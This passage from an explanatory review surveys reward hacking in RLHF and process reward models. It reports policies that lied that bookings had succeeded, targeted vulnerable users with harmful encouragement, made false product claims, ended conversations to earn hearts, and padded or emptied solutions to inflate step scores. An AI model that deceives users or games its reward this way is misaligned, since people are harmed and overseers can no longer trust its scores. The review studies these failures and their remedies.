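| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Nothing else differed, so the reward for hearts must have caused the 28% rise in the last row, unless the rise was due to chance. The 9.7% rise in the middle row is less certain because it only just passed the significance test, which treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

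The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness score fell, by 16% at the highest weight according to Han and colleagues, but that percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the helpfulness scorer used, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time.

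The policy trained with the highest weight on hearts also learned to exploit the reward by ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people tend to leave one as they finish a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

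This looks like a mistake in credit assignment. A user who reacts to a farewell with a heart may be thanking the assistant for the whole conversation, but the reward model's training data attaches the heart to the farewell. The policy can then earn the reward by saying goodbye warmly, without first being useful. Han and colleagues note that feedback at the end of a long conversation may reflect earlier responses or the user's own prompts.

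However, the extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If they had still received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The reported result for users was the number of hearts, not whether they returned or solved their problem, so it is unknown whether the warmer tone left them better off.

The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more believable. Adding a reward for predicted hearts, with a weight of 0.3, cut the other two rewards' share of the total weight from 100% to 77%, and the helpfulness score fell. But a different company ran the experiment on a different model, so it can't establish what went wrong with GPT-4o. To prevent the exploit, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

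### Simulated users who reward harm

Researchers can't ethically deploy an assistant to find out whether it learns to harm vulnerable people, so the evidence on the worst outcomes comes from simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on the ratings of its latest conversations.

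In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them, which the policy learned to do.

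Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This would look like an improvement in an A/B test based on thumbs ratings, because the harmed users' ratings go up.

The attempted remedies only partly worked. When GPT-4o-mini filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the policy stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Mixing in safety data did little to protect users seeking encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after the harmful training.

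The researchers controlled who rewarded what, so this design can isolate the cause, which the GPT-4o episode can't. But it assumes that some users reward harm, because Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made them do so. They also concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist and leave recognisable clues, but not how many real users are like this. The models also date from 2024, and the largest had 27 billion parameters.

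### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

One response to these problems is to rate each turn by what happens later in the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a common failure with a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to treat capitals or very common words. One reply guesses and writes the code, and another asks what the user wants. A judge that sees only the reply prefers the code because it looks more complete, even though the code turns out to be wrong.

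*CollabLLM* scores a reply as

reward = average of R(whole conversation) over simulated continuations

GPT-4o-mini simulates a user whose goal is hidden from the policy. R adds a score for completing the task to a judge's score for engagement, and subtracts up to 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The average R estimates the value function. The simulation stops after a few turns to save computing time, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between computation and quality. In the coding example, the question gets a clearly higher reward.

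The table compares the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model instructed to ask questions, and a version trained on these rewards with a form of DPO that generates new replies during training. The first row shows similarity to a target article.

| Task | Original | Told to ask questions | *CollabLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
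| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline. The absolute differences are 2 to 4 points, and on 200 maths problems a 4-point difference is eight problems.

As a more direct test, Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with the same kind of reward applied to the reply alone, with no simulated future. On the document task, training with the simulated future gave better results for similarity to the target, length and engagement. Since the components of the reward were the same, the improvement seems to come from looking ahead. However, GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so the policy may have learned partly to suit that model's behaviour.

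Training also made the policy ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% for the original model, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

The study with real people is encouraging. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. With *CollabLLM*, 56.9% of participants rated the document's quality as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model. This 17.6-point difference matches the 17.6% increase in satisfaction that the paper reports. Participants using *CollabLLM* also finished 10.4% sooner. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of *CollabLLM* rose, so an early rating would have understated the gap. But no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study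 can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of extra training on these tasks.

### Asking for a rating after the outcome

A simulated conversation still ends before the user acts on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, extend the simulation to the consequences. In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature and has to ask a shop's chatbot which of three items has it. The customer then buys one or leaves. Liang and colleagues measure the benefit, or utility, as follows:

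- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for an item without the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid

In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) both had it, but the resolution of Option B ($1,010) was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, so the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome recommended C, which has a utility of 1.

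An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. In *RLHS*, a separate model simulates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, and the customer rates the service after learning whether the item has the feature. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying.

Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers in training. When Llama 2 7B learned from their immediate ratings through PPO, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase has a utility below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. When it learned from ratings given after the outcome instead, average utility was +0.18. Utility was +0.12 when the much smaller Llama 2 simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that the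 simulation need not be very accurate.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before | Rating after | Utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

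The first ratings barely differ, although one chatbot was far more useful than the other. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that immediate satisfaction can fail to reflect the benefit people receive. But the purchases were staged. Participants shopped for a requirement the researchers gave them, read prepared replies, and covered only ten scenarios between them. Someone who has spent their own money might ask more questions or react more strongly to a bad purchase.

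The simulated customers were a reasonable substitute in this narrow setting. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer's judgment matched the majority's every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

Liang and colleagues also show a case where hindsight failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained on later ratings mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. The customer would have learned that A had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to lower the rating. Waiting for the outcome exposed false claims about the item people bought, but not the better option that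 the chatbot had left out. To penalise that omission, the rater would also need to see the items the customer did not buy.

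## What happens when a step or response reward is optimised hard

Training for longer, or giving a reward more weight, moves a policy further towards whatever the reward measures. Researchers have optimised both response-level and step-level rewards until the rewards failed. Most of the step-level experiments are in maths, where researchers can check the final answer to see when the reward has stopped tracking the quality of the work.

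### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a response-level reward is optimised hard. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the gold model peaked and then fell.

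For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. α sets how much quality improves early on, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and returns to zero, its starting level, when d reaches 7.4. For any positive α and β, the gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

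Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reducing β to 0.4 in the example raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5, but the gold score still falls afterwards. More training data also helped. Larger policies were no more prone to over-optimisation than smaller ones.

The researchers found a similar curve, with d in place of log d, for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n responses and the policy doesn't change. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it on values up to 60,000.

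Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline in quality by themselves. If a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, choosing responses with high rewards partly means choosing those whose noise happens to be high. Quality then improves less than the reward suggests, but under the paper's assumptions it still improves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to the change in responses as another source of error. An optimised policy writes responses that differ from those the reward model was trained on, and the model's accuracy on its training responses guarantees little about its accuracy on the new ones.

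A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula also fitted direct alignment methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so the policies were not simply exploiting a preference for long answers.

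### How padding raises a step-level reward

Step-level rewards have an extra weakness if the training system adds them up. Suppose a PRM gives every acceptable step 0.8, and a solution needs five steps. The policy can raise its total reward by adding fifteen acceptable but useless steps, for example by restating the question. In the last row of the table, the estimated chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the five useful steps, and the filler steps don't change it.

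| How the step rewards combine | 5 steps | 5 steps and 15 of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 4 | 16 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the changes in estimated success | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the step rewards gives a wrong answer with 20 steps a total of 16, but a right answer with five steps only 5, including an extra point for being right.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems, always with a reward for the right final answer. One version added a learned response-level score, and another added a PRM's score for every step.

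The response-level score made almost no difference, probably because the policy already had an exact check of the answer. With the PRM, solutions became much longer and accuracy fell. One solution started with sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but later steps contained only a word such as "ready" or "nothing". The PRM scored these steps between 0.12 and 0.20, but any positive score raises the total return, so the policy still gained by adding them. The total return was 146.42, of which a right answer could contribute at most 1.

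This is one of the closest comparisons of step-level and response-level learned rewards, since both versions used the same starting model and training algorithm. But the step scores could add up without limit, while the response-level score counted only once. One reward model also learned to judge steps, while the other learned to predict the final result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that judging steps is risky when the total is limited.

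Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two ways to limit how much a model can raise its total reward by adding filler steps. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a filler step that scores 0.12 gets −0.68, so adding steps can never raise the total. Delta uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel when the rewards are summed. Both methods made training more stable on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

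Padding also occurs outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge responses by writing critiques, with a process reward for how closely these matched human critiques. When this reward counted only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised unmatched points worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scorer to check for repetition first.

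### Elaborate mistakes and near-empty answers

A PRM can still be unsafe to optimise when its step scores are not added up. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs from two developers this way. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for errors, so they used its lowest step score.

The first test measured the average change in reward when solutions from ProcessBench, or their questions, were altered. It used two process reward models (PRMs), each with 7 billion parameters.

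| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes in wording. The reward from Skywork's PRM also changed little in response to false assumptions, which should have lowered it sharply. The paper's results for swapped questions are inconsistent. Its text describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as mostly missing it, but its summary figures show a larger average drop in reward for Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues also found that token strings chosen by an optimiser could greatly raise the smallest PRM's reward for flawed solutions.

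They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, using GRPO with the PRM's score as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policy trained with Skywork's PRM exploited its reward by writing elaborate but wrong solutions, while the one trained with Qwen's wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. The policy avoided errors by leaving out anything that could be wrong, as happens with cautious factual answers that omit most of what the user needs.

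Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the maths. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't show that the policy reasoned more correctly, since it still solved almost no problems in training.

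The test was hard for any reward, because a small policy that can hardly solve any AIME problems can most easily raise its score by exploiting the PRM. The result shows that a PRM can't safely be the only reward in such conditions, but the same PRM might still be useful on problems that the policy sometimes solves, or alongside a check of the answer.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested this more favourable case. They blame the usual practice of crediting each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Their method, PURE, treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. It gives that step's score to the step itself and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit.

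Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.6, and the third contains the error. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Before subtracting a baseline, this gives 1.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, so even the wrong step gets positive credit. PURE gives each of the first three steps −0.5 and the last 0. In practice, it uses a weighted sum in which the lowest score has nearly all the weight.

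Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on human step labels, then trained three policies on about 8,000 maths problems. The first policy's reward came only from the PRM, the second's only from a check of the final answer, and the third's from the PRM on every problem and the check on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Untrained | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and 10% checked |
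|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With the minimum, a PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two did best with all three models, but the 5-point lead over the answer check with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks because one benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points. The 49.3% average reported for the PRM alone seems to be an error, because the five scores behind it average 48.3%.

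With the summed reward, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. The policy had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. Checking a tenth of the answers did not prevent the collapse. Since both versions used the same PRM, this is good evidence that whether training works can depend on how step scores are combined.

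However, without an answer check, using the minimum delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the PRM's reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't show this decline. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

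They trace it to the PRM scoring each step using only the text before it, so its score for "Thank you" can't reflect that nothing follows. The egg answer has the same problem, because the missing time becomes an omission only when the policy stops. Taking the minimum step score makes the problem worse, because every further step is another chance of a low score. Checking the final answer corrects it, because a response without a solution gets no credit for correctness.

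Parts of the training system other than the PRM can also create exploits. In one version, Cheng and colleagues used the average step reward as a baseline and subtracted it from every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 in total reward, while a one-step solution loses only 0.1. The policy learned to write its whole solution as one long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The PRM had not changed, so the baseline caused the exploit.

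Checking the answer does not fully prevent this either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in the combined version, training collapsed at step 365. Shortly before, the policy had begun producing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check. Using a detector to mark these solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

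### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave in its original report. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and intermediate steps are hard to judge as correct or incorrect. According to the report, a learned process reward also leads to reward hacking and then needs retraining, which complicates the whole system.

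The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) objects more broadly to learned reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek avoided them, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because the model being trained learned to exploit both kinds during large-scale training, and retraining them was expensive. It instead trained R1-Zero with rules that checked the final answer and the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, so a response-level reward can withstand heavy optimisation when it comes from a reliable rule.

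DeepSeek still used learned response-level rewards for general requests, which no simple rule can check. But it used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. The R1 paper cites writing as a task for which a reliable reward model is hard to build. Developers therefore lack a reliable response-level check for the same qualities that are hardest to judge locally.

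DeepSeek reports its experience rather than a controlled comparison of step rewards and whole-response rewards. Its concern about hacking applies to any learned scorer, and only the difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to process rewards.

### Rewarding good steps only when the answer is right

One reply to DeepSeek is to keep the process reward but give it only when the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this kind of gate. It describes an agent that received separate rewards for good behaviour and correct answers. By step 1,302, the agent's total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The work argues that changing the reward weights would only move the exploit elsewhere, because the agent could still be rewarded for behaviour without being right.

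*H$^2$R* (2026) uses such a gate for maths. A wrong answer earns 0. A right one earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

where p is the process score. A right answer therefore earns between 0.6 and 1, and no amount of good process can make a wrong answer score higher. Accuracy was 45.65% with this gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. Without the gate, 34.2% of responses counted as hacks, meaning wrong answers with a process score of at least 3.

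The order of these results supports the gate, but the differences may amount to only a few answers. All three accuracies are consistent with a test set of 46 questions (21, 19 and 18 correct), and with a set that small, chance could explain the gap.

*StructReward* (2026), a method for questions about images, uses a similar rule and adds a small separate reward for format. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, regardless of how many steps match the reference solution.

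Gates can remove the learning signal on hard problems. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for visual evidence, multiplies the process score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. With groups of eight, a policy that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups. Partial credit would be most useful in these cases. However, when every response is right, the gated score can still rank them, which a plain answer check can't do.

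Another option is to use process rewards early and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO, with and without a process reward. The process reward, when given a fixed weight, kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. In 44.1% of runs, the agent used up its allowance of actions before finishing, compared with 0.3% when it was trained on the outcome reward alone.

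Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. On three types of task, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth, Fine Cut, the score was 0.141 higher than the untrained model's, compared with 0.050 higher with outcome rewards alone. In this experiment, the process reward seems to have helped the model start learning but to have been harmful as a long-term goal.

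All of these remedies depend on a trustworthy measure of the outcome. For an essay or a conversation, the gate would usually have to be another learned judge, which the policy could also exploit. Han and colleagues at Meta suggest a gate of this kind, which would reward predicted hearts only when a helpfulness model gives a high score. A farewell alone would then not earn the reward, as long as the helpfulness model stayed accurate.

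### Updating the scorer and rewarding progress

PRIME keeps training its reward model on final answers during reinforcement learning to keep it from becoming outdated. If the policy starts writing "Thank you" instead of a solution, the answer check marks those responses wrong, and the reward model can learn to score them low. PRIME needs no step labels because each update uses only final answers. This answers part of DeepSeek's objection about retraining, but Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still rely heavily on verified answers. Updating a scorer with its own scores would not correct its mistakes.

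Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer, which they call progress. They estimate that chance by having a separate policy complete the solution. Progress is an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense, and Jia and colleagues proved that an advantage is safe to use as a step reward.

The guarantee holds for exact values, but estimates can be wrong. Padding can't increase the total without limit, but the policy can still gain by making the final estimate too high. The Skywork run in *Reward Under Attack* tests this weakness, because the score for the last step is what the changes would add up to, apart from the starting value. That policy raised its score through style and solved hardly any problems. Replacing the last estimate with the verified result would have removed the gain.

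### Whether finer rewards are easier to exploit

Reference works disagree about whether process rewards are harder to hack than outcome rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists process reward models (PRMs) as harder to hack than models that score only the outcome. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant, but because they check answers against the truth, which is unrelated to how finely they divide a response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as easier to hack if developers specify them badly. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models for reasoning finds that PRMs are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

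The experiments suggest that these failures have causes other than granularity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that a single learned score for each response also fails when optimised hard, so learned rewards are vulnerable at either level. PURE isolates the effect of adding up scores by using the same PRM with two ways of combining them. Training with the sum failed by step 25, while training with the minimum lasted until about step 270. The answer check in PURE and the gate in *H²R* suggest that tying the process reward to a verified outcome helps further.

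Checking only the outcome has a different weakness, because a policy can reach right answers through bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that invented reasoning can then earn the same reward as sound reasoning. If users need a correct explanation as well as a correct answer, the steps must also be assessed, and a gate can add this assessment without rewarding wrong answers.

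There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that granularity is the cause. If token or step rewards always add up to the response-level reward, apart from a constant for the prompt, both versions overrate a flawed response by the same amount. Finer rewards then create no new exploits, although they may help the policy find existing ones sooner. New exploits appear when a scorer rates each step separately and the totals no longer track the rating of the whole response. With twenty step scores, the policy has twenty chances to benefit from an error, and if the scores are added up, it can repeat the kind of step that the scorer overrates most.

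None of these experiments compares rewards of different granularity at equal optimisation pressure. Comparing them after equal numbers of training steps would be unfair, because models often learn faster from dense rewards. Comparing them at equal distance from the starting model would also be unfair. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar change in quality, and they warn against using this distance to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared on true quality at the same reward-model score.

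A fair test could use that comparison by training two copies of a policy, one on a reward model's score at the end of each response and the other on the change in that score after every token. Human readers or a much stronger judge would then rate both copies at points where they had reached the same average score. If the ratings matched, finer rewards would only make over-optimisation happen sooner. If the token-level copy was rated lower, splitting the score across tokens would itself be causing harm.

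*RED* already divides a reward in this way. In its question-answering results with Llama 3, the reward model's score rose but GPT-4's verdict hardly changed, which would be consistent with faster over-optimisation. But one measurement at the end of training can't show whether ordinary PPO would have reached the same point later.
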